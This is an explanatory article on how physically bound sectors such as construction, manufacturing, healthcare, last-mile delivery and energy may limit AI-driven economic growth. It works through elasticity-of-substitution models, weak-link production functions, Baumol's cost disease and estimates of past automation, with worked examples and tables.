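# Physical bottlenecks to AI-driven growth: construction, manufacturing, healthcare, last-mile delivery and energy

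## The five sectors, and what it means for people to set the pace

Physical bottlenecks to AI-driven growth are the parts of an economy that stay slow when artificial intelligence (AI) makes desk work fast and cheap. Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of total output, includes houses, machine tools, hip operations, parcel deliveries and electricity as well as software and legal advice. People still do much of the work needed to produce these physical goods and services, using equipment that can take years to build and under permits that can take as long to get. Whether this holds back AI-driven growth depends largely on five sectors: construction, manufacturing, healthcare, last-mile delivery (the final trip from a local depot to the customer's door) and energy.

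By late 2026 AI systems can finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Robots have improved too, but no machine on the market can do the range of physical work that an ordinary builder, nurse or courier does in a week.

Trend growth in GDP per person in the world's leading economy has never passed three per cent a year, according to *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by a journalist and an AI researcher. That record includes the growth that came with steam, electricity and the internet.

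### The argument in three premises

The case for physical bottlenecks runs as follows.

1. Physical output is essential to total output.
2. Much physical work will stay with people for some time.
3. The number of those people, and what each of them produces in an hour, grows slowly.

If all three hold, AI cannot raise growth far until machines take over the physical work.

The first premise depends on how poorly one kind of output substitutes for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The Gradient essay imagines an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI makes writing a hundred times faster but leaves construction unchanged. Because think-pieces can't replace buildings, buildings become relatively more valuable, which offsets some of the gains from writing, and the economy may only double in size. The economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors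 reached a similar result in 2017 for an economy in which AI also produces new ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result as growth that could in principle be unbounded but is limited by the sectors that are hard to improve. The premise is weaker for goods and services with digital substitutes than for those without, such as roofs and hip joints. A video call can replace a business flight, for example, and patients can get a good deal of medical advice without a visit.

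The second premise draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people, such as walking and grasping, tend to be hard for machines. How strong the premise must be depends on computing power, and *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), which builds on a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, separates two cases. If computing power has a ceiling, people can keep some physical work simply because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, people are sure to keep work only if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated at any cost. The second condition is far more demanding, and the paper assumes that essential physical tasks exist without showing which they are. It is therefore safer to read the premise as a claim that physical automation will come late, which is enough to matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes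 a 2026 model in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

*The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) gives current figures for the third premise. Over the year to October 2026, US payrolls grew by 2.1 per cent in healthcare, 1.6 per cent in utilities, 1.5 per cent in construction, 0.9 per cent among couriers and messengers, and 0.6 per cent in manufacturing. A surge in AI-driven demand would require much faster growth. Slow hiring may reflect a shortage of workers, or it may only mean that employers wanted few extra people, and pay helps to distinguish the two. Average hourly earnings rose 4.7 per cent in construction and 5.9 per cent in utilities, against 3.1 per cent across private employers, which fits a shortage of workers in those two sectors. In private education and health services,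 which the bureau reports together, pay rose only 2.0 per cent, even though healthcare payrolls grew fastest of the five. One year of data is not conclusive, but it gives some reason to doubt that a single labour shortage explains slow hiring in all five sectors.

### How large the sectors are

The output figures in the table come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), the US government's accounts of value added by industry. The job counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll survey. Value added is what an industry sells minus what it buys from other firms, so no dollar is counted twice.

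| Sector as the statistics define it | Value added, 2025 | Share of GDP | Payroll jobs, October 2026 | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $1,341 billion | 4.4% | 8.4 million | 5.3% |
| Manufacturing | $2,875 billion | 9.3% | 12.7 million | 8.0% |
| Health care and social assistance | $2,371 billion | 7.7% | 24.0 million | 15.1% |
| Transport and warehousing | about $960 billion (2024) | 3.3% | 6.6 million | 4.2% |
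| Utilities | $508 billion | 1.6% | 0.6 million | 0.4% |

The shares are approximate and based on a GDP of about $30.8 trillion in 2025 and $29.3 trillion in 2024. The dollar figure for manufacturing is the average of the Bureau of Economic Analysis's annualized figures for the first three quarters of 2025. The figure for transport is the Bureau's 2024 total for transport and utilities, $1,442 billion, minus $477 billion for utilities.

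Three of the rows cover more than the sectors they stand for. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' health series includes social assistance, such as child care; healthcare alone has 18.6 million jobs, or 11.7 per cent of payroll jobs. Last-mile delivery has no separate row in the output accounts. The nearest job counts are 1.1 million for couriers and messengers and 0.6 million for the Postal Service, together about 1.1 per cent of payroll jobs. These counts exclude self-employed drivers who find deliveries through an app. The bureau's utilities series includes gas and water. Electricity alone ranged between 1.2 and 1.7 per cent of GDP in the years covered by the bureau's *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2022).

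By their widest definitions, the five rows add up to a little over a quarter of GDP and about a third of payroll jobs. The Gradient essay gives a higher figure, over a third of GDP, but for a different group of sectors (housing, energy, transport and healthcare). Payroll figures understate construction because they leave out the self-employed. A Bureau of Labor Statistics household survey that includes them found 12.1 million people working in construction in 2025, about 7.5 per cent of everyone at work outside farming. Of the construction workers, 1.6 million worked for themselves without a company.

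Other countries have a different mix of sectors. Manufacturing made up 9.7 per cent of US value added in the second quarter of 2026, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing*, but it makes up roughly 15 per cent worldwide. A limit on factory output would therefore slow world growth more than the US figures imply.

The table includes desk jobs as well as physical ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classes 6.1 million of the 8.4 million people on construction payrolls as construction workers, and 8.8 million of the 12.7 million in manufacturing as production workers. The remaining 27 per cent of construction staff and 31 per cent of manufacturing staff include managers, estimators, buyers and clerks, and AI can already help with much of what they do. Some of the desk work is also done outside these sectors, by architectural and engineering firms,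 which employ another 1.8 million people and which the statistics count under professional services.

### Tasks, bottlenecks and the 1/h bound

A task is a unit of work within a job or process that a person or a machine can do, such as reading a scan or soldering a pipe joint. A job combines many tasks, so AI can do half of an estimator's tasks without replacing any estimators.

The rate-limiting step sets the speed of a whole process, so speeding up any other step gains little. If a household's washing machine takes forty minutes per load and its dryer takes ninety, a faster washing machine only adds to the pile of wet clothes waiting for the dryer.

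In an economy, a bottleneck is a part of production whose slow growth holds back total output even when everything else becomes plentiful. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* restates Restrepo's formal definition, in which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if either the economy does the task in unlimited amounts or the value of doing it once more rises without limit. Laying foundations plausibly meets this definition, while writing brochures for new houses probably does not.

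A short formula shows how much a slow step can cost. Let *h* be the fraction of the original time that nothing can shorten, and let everything else become *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

As *s* grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*h*. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the reasoning in 1967 to show how little a program gains from extra processors when part of it must run in sequence. If 40 per cent of the time stays with people, speeding up everything else tenfold makes the process 2.2 times faster, speeding it up a hundredfold makes the process just under 2.5 times faster, and no further improvement can raise that above 2.5. The formula gives the doubling in the think-piece economy if writing and building each took half the time to begin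 with.

The bound assumes that the steps follow one another and that the people's part stays exactly as slow as before. When applied to the output of a workforce, it also assumes that workers freed by AI can move into the slow task. Take a firm of 100 people that builds ten houses a year, with 60 of its staff at desks and 40 on site, and let AI take over all the desk work. If the 60 retrain and join the crews, 100 builders can put up 25 houses a year, the full factor of 2.5. If none of them can do building work, the firm still builds ten houses, though they cost less to produce and 60 people are free to work elsewhere. The factor 1/*h* is therefore the ceiling on the gain in output when workers move freely into the slow task, and the actual gain may be much smaller.

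A ceiling of 2.5 still leaves room for fast growth, however. At three per cent a year, an economy takes 31 years to become 2.5 times as large, so one that did it in ten would be growing at more than three times the historical maximum. How much a bottleneck matters depends on the size of *h*. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the final constraint is human checking of AI's work, and that even if AI carries out 99 per cent of the execution, the remaining one per cent of essential human oversight prevents a growth singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit. That may be right about unlimited growth, but if the one per cent is a share of time, the bound still permits a hundredfold gain. A physical share of 30 or 40 per cent would limit growth far sooner.

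### Four reasons a step stays slow

Knowing which step is slow does not tell anyone how to speed it up. The remedy depends on the cause.

A step has a capability limit when no machine can do it well enough. For example, today's robots probably can't replace a corroded valve at the back of a cramped cupboard, a job a plumber does partly by feel. These limits shift as machines improve. In 2023 the essay in The Gradient gave tying shoelaces as an example of something machines still could not do, and the next year robot arms at Google DeepMind tied them in a laboratory.

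Under a capacity limit, people know how to do the work but have to wait for equipment, materials or connections. For example, a family that buys an electric car might wait months for the electricity company to install a larger supply cable. If the cable is out of stock, a cleverer electrician can't install it any sooner.

A step can also face a permission limit, which means that law, licensing, liability or local consent holds it up. For example, a homeowner with the money, the drawings and an available builder may still have to wait for the council to approve an extra storey.

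A preference limit exists because customers or patients want a person to do the work. Many people who need help washing after an operation would refuse a machine that did it perfectly well. The Gradient essay notes that healthcare combines emotional support with diagnosis and prescription.

Real cases often mix these. The essay quotes the journalist Callum Williams on London Underground train drivers, who earn close to twice the national median although the technology to replace them partly or wholly has existed for decades. Replacing them would take both permission, because unions and politicians would have to agree, and capacity, because older lines would need new trains and signals.

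### If robots were free tomorrow

The same thought experiment helps to separate the causes of delay in every sector. Suppose that robots as capable as people were available tomorrow, free and in any number. They could do whatever a competent worker can do, to the same standard, and work through the night, but they would have no superhuman strength or speed. This assumption removes capability limits, wages and staff shortages, so any remaining delay comes from capacity, permission or preference.

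Suppose a house extension takes 25 weeks: three for drawings and paperwork, eight for the permit, four for the windows to arrive and ten for building, one after the other. AI that does the drawings and paperwork in an afternoon cuts the total to about 22 weeks. Free robots working in shifts might then cut the building to three weeks, much of which would be spent waiting for concrete and plaster to dry. The project would then take 15 weeks, about 1.7 times as fast as at the start. Twelve of those weeks are for the permit and the windows, which extra robots on the site wouldn't shorten.

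The word "tomorrow" matters because, given a few years, free robots could build and staff more window factories. A capacity limit therefore tends to shrink once labour is plentiful, at a pace that depends on how long the factories take to build. By contrast, a legal eight-week period for neighbours to object lasts eight weeks however many robots are available. If a sector would speed up greatly in the experiment, people were setting its pace and it needs better robots. If it would barely change, even complete success in robotics would leave its customers waiting, and speeding it up would take more equipment, different rules or a change in what people will accept.

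## When a slow part of the economy limits the whole

The 1/*h* bound applies to a process whose steps are fixed. An economy is more flexible, because people can buy less of what stays slow and expensive and more of what has become cheap. The first premise, that physical output is essential to total output, depends on how far people can make that switch.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the price of one input falls by 1 per cent relative to another, buyers use about σ per cent more of it relative to the other. Suppose a furniture maker spends $100 a day on design and $100 on carpentry, and AI halves the price of design. If σ is 1, the firm uses twice as much design per hour of carpentry and still splits its spending equally between the two. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much design per hour of carpentry, perhaps by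 selling made-to-measure versions of a simple shelf, and design grows to two-thirds of its costs. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much, because a table needs only so much design, and design shrinks to 41 per cent of its costs.

If the value is above 1, enough design could in principle make up for missing carpentry. If it is below 1, no amount of design can, and carpentry comes to account for nearly the whole cost as design becomes almost free.

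### Weak links

A production function is a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use one in which σ between tasks is below 1. For two equally important tasks with outputs *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, total output is

*Y* = [(1/*Y*₁)^*k* + (1/*Y*₂)^*k*]^(−1/*k*), where *k* = (1 − σ)/σ.

At σ = 0.3, their preferred value, *k* is about 2.33. One unit of each task gives a total of 0.74. Ten units of the first task and one of the second give 0.998, and an infinite amount of the first gives exactly 1. Total output can never exceed the output of the scarcer task.

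Each task is therefore a weak link, an essential task whose low output caps the total. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 named his version after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Office work has weak links too. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

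In the model, machines and workers can fully replace each other within a task, but it is hard to substitute one task for another. A task's output is the number of machines times what each produces, plus the number of workers times what each produces, so firms use whichever is cheaper. For example, a combine harvester can replace every worker who threshes grain, but more threshing can't make up for a field that wasn't sown.

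### What unlimited improvement is worth

Jones and Tonetti use this function to account for past growth and simulate future growth. They begin with a simpler exercise, asking how much total output would rise if AI made some tasks infinitely productive overnight and left all the others unchanged.

Call the output of the improved tasks *A* and that of the unimproved tasks *U*, with weights *a* and *u* for their importance. The production function then becomes

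1/*Y*^*k* = *a*/*A*^*k* + *u*/*U*^*k*.

In competitive markets, each group's share of total cost equals its share of the sum on the right. If the improved tasks start with a cost share of *s*, the unimproved tasks account for 1 − *s* of that sum. Now let *A* grow without limit. The first term disappears and only the second remains, so the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − *s* times its old value. Output to the power *k* must rise by the inverse, 1/(1 − *s*), and taking the *k*th root gives

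new output / old output = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The result depends on how much of the economy AI improves (*s*) and on σ. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3. For a more ambitious case, Jones and Tonetti note that labour earns about two-thirds of GDP and suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work that AI could take over completely, which makes *s* one-third.

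The same formula can be applied to the five physical sectors, assuming that they do not improve at all while every other part of the economy becomes infinitely productive. By their widest definitions, these sectors produce about 26 per cent of GDP. Raising the figure to 28 per cent allows for some physical work that the national accounts record elsewhere.

| What AI improves without limit | Share left unimproved | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
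|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 98% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work | 67% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything outside the five sectors | 28% | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 46 times |

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula reduces to the 1/*h* bound, with *h* as the share left unimproved. The limit on output is lower than 1/*h* when σ is below 0.5 and much higher when σ is above it. In the last row, the same five sectors limit output to 1.7 times its present level at one plausible value of σ and to 46 times at another. The exact share matters less than σ, since with 26 per cent left unimproved the three figures would be 1.8, 3.8 and 57.

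The last row is also generous to AI because it assumes that all work outside the five sectors becomes infinitely productive, including the large amount of physical work done in restaurants, farms, hotels, shops and cleaning firms. An economy in which AI improves only desk work is closer to the middle row. Still, a gain of 1.7 times spread over 20 years would add nearly three percentage points a year to growth.

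When σ is low, making cognitive work infinitely productive raises output barely more than making it ten times as productive. At σ = 0.3, both raise output by about 19 per cent. At σ = 0.75, the tenfold improvement multiplies output by 1.8 and the infinite one by 3.4, so AI progress beyond tenfold would still be worth having.

### Where the freed workers go

The formula holds the output of the slow tasks fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that people whose desk work AI takes over will build, nurse or drive instead. A calculation with the same production function shows how much this can matter, though Jones and Tonetti do not carry it out themselves.

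Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks, each done by the same number of people. Machines then take over 95 per cent of the tasks and do them in unlimited amounts. If the displaced workers do no other work, the remaining tasks yield as much as before, and total output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.3, that factor is 3.6.

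If all the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks instead, each of those tasks has 20 times as many people and produces 20 times as much. Those tasks are now the only limit on output, so the total rises by another factor of 20. The overall factor becomes 20 × 20^(σ/(1 − σ)) = 20^(1/(1 − σ)), or about 72 at σ = 0.3. The table gives the results for smaller shares of automation and for the case where half of the displaced workers move.

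| Share of tasks automated without limit | Nobody moves | Half move | Everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 72% | 1.7 times | 3.9 times | 6.2 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 38 times | 72 times |

The house-building firm is the extreme case of this calculation, in which σ is zero. It did not increase the number of houses it built until its office staff joined the crews.

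Workers' ability to move between tasks therefore matters as much as σ, but the figures in the right-hand columns are upper limits. The calculation assumes that every worker is equally good at every task. In practice, people have to retrain, and how quickly they can retrain determines how much of the gain arrives in any one decade. The calculation also assumes that the slow tasks need no equipment. A hospital that triples its nurses without adding beds or operating theatres will not treat three times as many patients, and a larger crew does not help a power station that is waiting for a transformer. Finally, the five sectors already employ about a third of the people on US payrolls, so their workforce could only triple even if everyone else joined them.

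### How large the elasticity is

Most of the evidence on σ comes from a related question, how easily firms replace workers with machines. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are almost always below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which Gechert and colleagues argue for an average of 0.3, Oberfield and Raval's range of 0.5 to 0.7, and Young's of about 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms hand more tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

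That reasoning depends on machines and workers being perfect substitutes within each task. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) give the example of a firm making a dance video, which needs both dancing and code. Software can replace a programmer to some degree, and better code can replace good dancing to a different degree. Data on the firm's total spending on software and staff combine these two kinds of substitution. The elasticity between tasks can be estimated from those data only if people and software are perfect substitutes within each task, which Bontadini and colleagues consider a very strong assumption.

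Computers provide a second piece of evidence. Chips now carry about 50 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, and computing has become correspondingly cheap. In the furniture maker's accounts, a fall in the price of design reduced its share of costs only if σ was below 1. Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in US business, where the share of income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent.

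Bontadini and colleagues find, however, that the share of US business income going to software capital, which includes research on software and AI, has risen sharply since 2017. Most of the rise was in the industries that produce software, and it was modest elsewhere. Part of this difference comes from how the national accounts treat cloud services. When a bank rents AI through the cloud, the accounts record a purchase of services by the bank and capital income for the cloud provider, although the bank uses the capital. This hides some of the spread of AI to other industries and lowers estimates of σ there. Adding cloud payments back noticeably raises the figure for the rest of the economy, but the data don't separate AI from ordinary computing. The computer evidence therefore still favours a σ below 1, though less firmly than the hardware evidence alone.

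### What the pandemic showed about remote work

Matthew Barnett reached a very different estimate in a 2025 analysis for the research group Epoch AI. He used GPT-4o, a language model, to label the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do 34 per cent of them remotely. He then asked how much the economy would grow if AI took over all remote work, which required a value of σ between remote and in-person work.

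Barnett uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a rough test of how easily remote work can replace in-person work. About a third of US workers switched to working from home, yet GDP fell by only about 9 per cent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, even though many people had stopped working altogether. He argues that output should have fallen much further if the two kinds of work were strong complements. He fitted a production function to the data and got an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 12.9, but warns readers to take it "with a huge grain of salt". He also looked at estimates of σ between skilled and unskilled labour, which mostly lie between 1 and 3, though correcting for publication bias may bring them closer to 4.

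Barnett settled on a range for σ from 0.5, a pessimistic value taken from studies of food and other goods, to 10. He assumed that half of the displaced workers would find in-person work and that AI would multiply the supply of remote labour by 100 to 1,000. GDP then roughly doubles at σ = 0.5 and grows more than tenfold at σ = 10. Much of the increase in the lower estimate comes from workers moving to in-person work. If none moved, the static formula would put GDP at about 1.5 times its original level rather than nearly twice.

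The pandemic is weak evidence for the high end of this range. The tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to remote work. Accountants working from home showed that accounting can be done remotely, but not whether more accounting could make up for less construction. Barnett raises this possibility and replies that it would only mean AI could take over a larger share of work. That is a fair reply about the size of *s*, but it doesn't support a σ of 10. Government spending also held up output during the lockdowns, and GDP figures missed some losses of quality. For example, school districts that taught remotely had significantly worse results, but national accounts value public schooling largely by what it costs.

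Even a correct estimate of a high σ applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. Suppose people value an online course and a classroom course equally. The online course takes three hours of desk work and one hour of physical work, to pack and deliver the materials. The classroom course takes one hour of desk work and three hours of physical work in the room. With 100 hours of each kind of work available, the economy can run 25 courses of each type, or 50 in all.

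If AI supplies more desk hours, providers switch from classroom to online courses, and every four extra desk hours allow one more course. Four extra physical hours would also allow one more, so the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes and an economist would measure an infinite σ. At 300 desk hours, however, the economy runs 100 online courses and no classroom ones, and deliveries take up all 100 physical hours. Output has doubled, but further desk work can't raise it without more deliveries.

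Real economies have many more products and would reach their limits more gradually. Barnett's estimate relies on data from the pandemic, which changed where about a third of workers did their jobs. No amount of data from a change of that size can show what happens when remote labour increases a thousandfold.

### When more intelligence stops helping

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) model physical and desk work separately. Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labour economist, set out to find which assumptions separate AI researchers who expect explosive growth from economists who don't.

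Their economy has two sectors. The intelligence sector covers work that people or machines can do without a body on the spot, such as writing and programming. The physical sector covers everything that needs presence, including highly skilled work such as surgery and arguing a case in court. Each sector combines its own kind of capital with labour, and workers move freely between the two. Total output combines physical output *P* with intelligence output *I*:

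*Y* = [τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here τ is the weight of the physical sector and σ the elasticity between the two sectors. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so as AI makes *I* enormous, *I*^ρ shrinks toward zero and total output approaches τ^(1/ρ)*P*, a fixed multiple of physical output. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. *Intelligence saturation*, Kording's essay for general readers, compares it to a baseball batter with an infinitely clever brain, who would still miss some balls because arms move only so fast.

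This ceiling is the same one that the static formula gives, though it is derived differently. Kording and Marinescu set σ at 0.6, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Both values are below 1, but they imply very different ceilings. If the physical sector starts with 28 per cent of income and its output stays fixed, total output can grow to about 6.7 times its initial level when σ is 0.6, which makes the exponent σ/(1 − σ) equal to 1.5, compared with 1.7 times when σ is 0.3.

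The values in the model have uneven support.

| Parameter | Baseline value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between physical and intelligence output | 0.6 | Borrowed from estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing |
| Elasticity within the intelligence sector | 2.2 | Borrowed from estimates for similar traded goods |
| Workers in the physical sector at the start | 30% | Share of US workers whose jobs require using their feet or legs |
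| Weight of the physical sector, τ | 0.20 | Illustrative |

The first number matters most, and Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has measured it directly. They chose τ to illustrate a case in which wages first rise and then fall. Early on, cheap intelligence makes every physical worker more productive, much as better plans help a builder. Later, so many displaced office workers move into physical jobs that pay there falls. With τ at 0.35 instead of 0.20, wages rise throughout. Moving workers into physical jobs can therefore raise total output while lowering what each of them earns, at least if the stocks of AI and physical equipment stay fixed, as they do in that simulation.

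In another simulation, AI capital doubles every six months and takes over all intelligence work within five years. Wages then rise quickly and level off, because the fixed supply of physical capital and labour stops further AI from adding much. With σ between the sectors raised to 1.33 and AI doubling only every two years, wages dip during the transition and then grow without a ceiling. The disagreement between economists and AI researchers is therefore largely about whether σ between physical and intelligence output is above or below 1.

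As evidence that it is below, Kording and Marinescu point to information technology, which added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, despite the enormous fall in the cost of computing. This fits saturation, but it could also be explained by slow adoption or by the limited abilities of earlier software, which in 1995 could not take over a programmer's job.

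### How fixed the ceiling is

The saturation result assumes that physical output stays constant, and several critics dispute this assumption rather than the value of σ. One reader of Kording's essay objected that if robots are limited mainly by their intelligence rather than their bodies, smarter AI will speed up physical work too. In the model, *P* would then rise along with *I*, raising the ceiling.

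Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes two related criticisms of Jones and Tonetti's model. First, the model assumes that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas in practice inventors have a strong reason to work on a bottleneck because improving it is so valuable. Second, the model treats machines only as replacements for workers within a task. Many people instead use AI alongside their own work, which may make them more productive at the tasks people still do. An electrician who photographs an unfamiliar fuse box and gets a wiring diagram in seconds still does the rewiring, but finishes sooner.

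Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) further objects that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer consist of human labour. This is slightly overstated, because the formula is the same whether the scarce input is a nurse or an electrical transformer, and the post also predicts that energy will limit growth after robots arrive. But a task that passes from people to machines can expand as fast as someone can build the machines, which may be much faster than a workforce grows.

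These objections matter because slow tasks largely determine total output once everything else is plentiful. At the ceiling, total output is a fixed multiple of what the slow tasks produce, so a 10 per cent improvement in all of them raises the whole economy's output by 10 per cent, while further improvement in desk work adds almost nothing.

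## How far slow physical work delays growth over time

The ceilings in the static formula describe one-off gains, such as an economy growing to 1.7 times its former size and then stopping. Whether growth continues depends on how fast people get better at the tasks they keep and how fast machines take over more of those tasks.

### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol's cost disease is the rise in the relative cost and spending share of sectors whose productivity grows slowly. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol used the example of a string quartet to explain why concerts, schools and hospitals keep getting more expensive. Playing a Schubert quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did in the 1820s, but the musicians earn far more because concert halls have to compete for staff with industries where productivity has risen.

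A sector can have cost disease without being a bottleneck. Suppose that in an economy of 100 workers, half make phones and half care for patients. If phone-making becomes ten times as productive and ten phone makers become carers, the remaining 40 make eight times as many phones as before, and patients get 20 per cent more care. An hour of care now costs ten times as many phones, and care's share of spending has risen from 50 to 60 per cent, even though people have more of both.

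Now suppose that the two goods are electric heaters and electricity, and that every heater needs a fixed supply of power. Workers become ten times as productive at making heaters. Because extra heaters are useless without more power, about 91 of the 100 workers end up in power stations, and the number of heaters in use rises only 1.8 times. The price of electricity measured in heaters rises tenfold, just as the price of care measured in phones did. A sector is holding the others back if they couldn't keep expanding while its output stayed the same. A rising price doesn't show this, because it occurs in both examples.

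Cost disease can slow growth even where no bottleneck halts production. Total output grows at roughly the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by spending. If care grows by 0.5 per cent a year and everything else by 10 per cent, total output grows by about 5.3 per cent when care takes half of spending, but by only about 1.5 per cent when care takes nine-tenths. Care's share of spending rises if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between care and other goods is below 1.

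### Bottleneck work and supplementary work

Pascual Restrepo makes a similar distinction formally in his growth model. He calls work that is not a bottleneck supplementary, meaning that output can grow without limit even if the amount of that work stays fixed and the value of one more unit of it stays finite. In the model, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work as computing power expands. People may keep some supplementary work without slowing growth.

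Electricity supply is a bottleneck by this definition, because factories, data centres and robots will always need some electricity, however efficient they become. If generation stopped growing while the economy expanded, the value of an extra kilowatt-hour would keep rising. Not every job in the industry is a bottleneck, though. Connecting new power stations is one for as long as each station needs a crew, but answering questions about bills probably isn't.

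Bedside care is harder to classify, but it seems supplementary, because a country could double its factories and power stations without any extra nursing. A shortage of care would therefore not hold back other industries as a shortage of power would. Sick workers produce less, but that matters less as machines do more of the work.

But care is also part of total output. If no quantity of other goods can make up for missing care, its value rises without limit as those goods become abundant, and care is a bottleneck. Whether this happens depends on what people want at incomes many times higher than today's, which nobody has measured. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model assumes that σ is below 1 across all tasks. This makes every task a bottleneck, so slow care slows growth in their model even where it doesn't stop factories from expanding.

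### What past automation contributed

In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti use the weak-link model to estimate how much of past US growth came from automation. The figures below are from their March 2026 draft, which they marked as preliminary. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the newest version as a working paper on 23 November 2026.

Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by 1.2 per cent a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023. In the model, a firm hands a task to a machine at the moment when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. This gives

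TFP growth = *b* + *c* × (*m* − *p*),

where *m* is how fast machines improve at their tasks each year, *p* is how fast people improve at theirs, and *c* is capital's share of income. The baseline *b* is *p* plus growth from other sources, such as better-quality goods.

Statistics offices do not measure *m* or *p*, so Jones and Tonetti infer them from the pace of automation. When machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at any task. Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 per cent a year, while machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, this concentration adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points a year, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1 per cent. Since capital's share averaged 35 per cent, machines must have improved about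 3.6 points a year faster than people to produce the observed US TFP growth.

These are bounds rather than point estimates, and they rest on the assumption that firms first automate tasks with above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, because tasks that are hard for people also take a lot of labour.

| Sector | Machines' minimum lead over people, points a year | Same, if automation was half as fast | Minimum share of TFP growth lost by freezing automation |
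|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 3.6 | 0.1 | 87% (from 1950) |
| Agriculture | 3.2 | 0.7 | 28% (from 1950) |
| Motor vehicles | 5.5 | 1.4 | 57% (from 1987) |
| Retail | 8.5 | 2.2 | 50% (from 1987) |
| Computers | 9.5 | 2.0 | 20% (from 1987) |
| Software | 3.8 | −1.0 | 50% (from 1987) |

The last column shows what would have happened if machines had kept improving at their historical pace, but firms could use them only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950. Those tasks would have become very cheap, and spending would have shifted to everything else. Capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42 per cent, and further improvements in machines would hardly have mattered. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth after 1950 would not have happened.

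This suggests that improving existing equipment in a physical sector brings smaller and smaller gains. A faster crane does little for a building site where people still hang every door, and a machine that hung doors would help more. The evidence for the five sectors is thin, however, because the table gives separate figures only for manufacturing, through cars and computers.

### ChatGPT as a historian of automation

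No statistical office records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that finds and summarises sources, to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that were part of the work both in 1950 and today. It then estimated how automated each task was at various dates. For private business, the unweighted average across tasks rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023.

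Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement", and in their January 2026 draft they described it as the key weak link in their results. The results are sensitive to it. If tasks passed to machines at half the estimated rate, as in the third column of the table, concentration explains only about 1.2 points of labour productivity growth. The baseline could then be as high as 1.1 per cent a year, nearly all of TFP growth, and machines might have improved only 0.1 points faster than people.

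The March draft gives no figure for lost growth in that case, but the equation implies one. Even at the 2023 capital share of 42 per cent, a lead of 0.1 points adds about 0.04 points to annual growth, so the guaranteed loss from freezing automation falls from 87 per cent of TFP growth to about 3 per cent. The loss was less sensitive to the measure in an earlier calculation with σ at 0.5, in Jones and Tonetti's slides from January 2026. Halving the measure there cut the loss from 134 per cent to 45 per cent, where a loss above 100 per cent means that TFP would have fallen.

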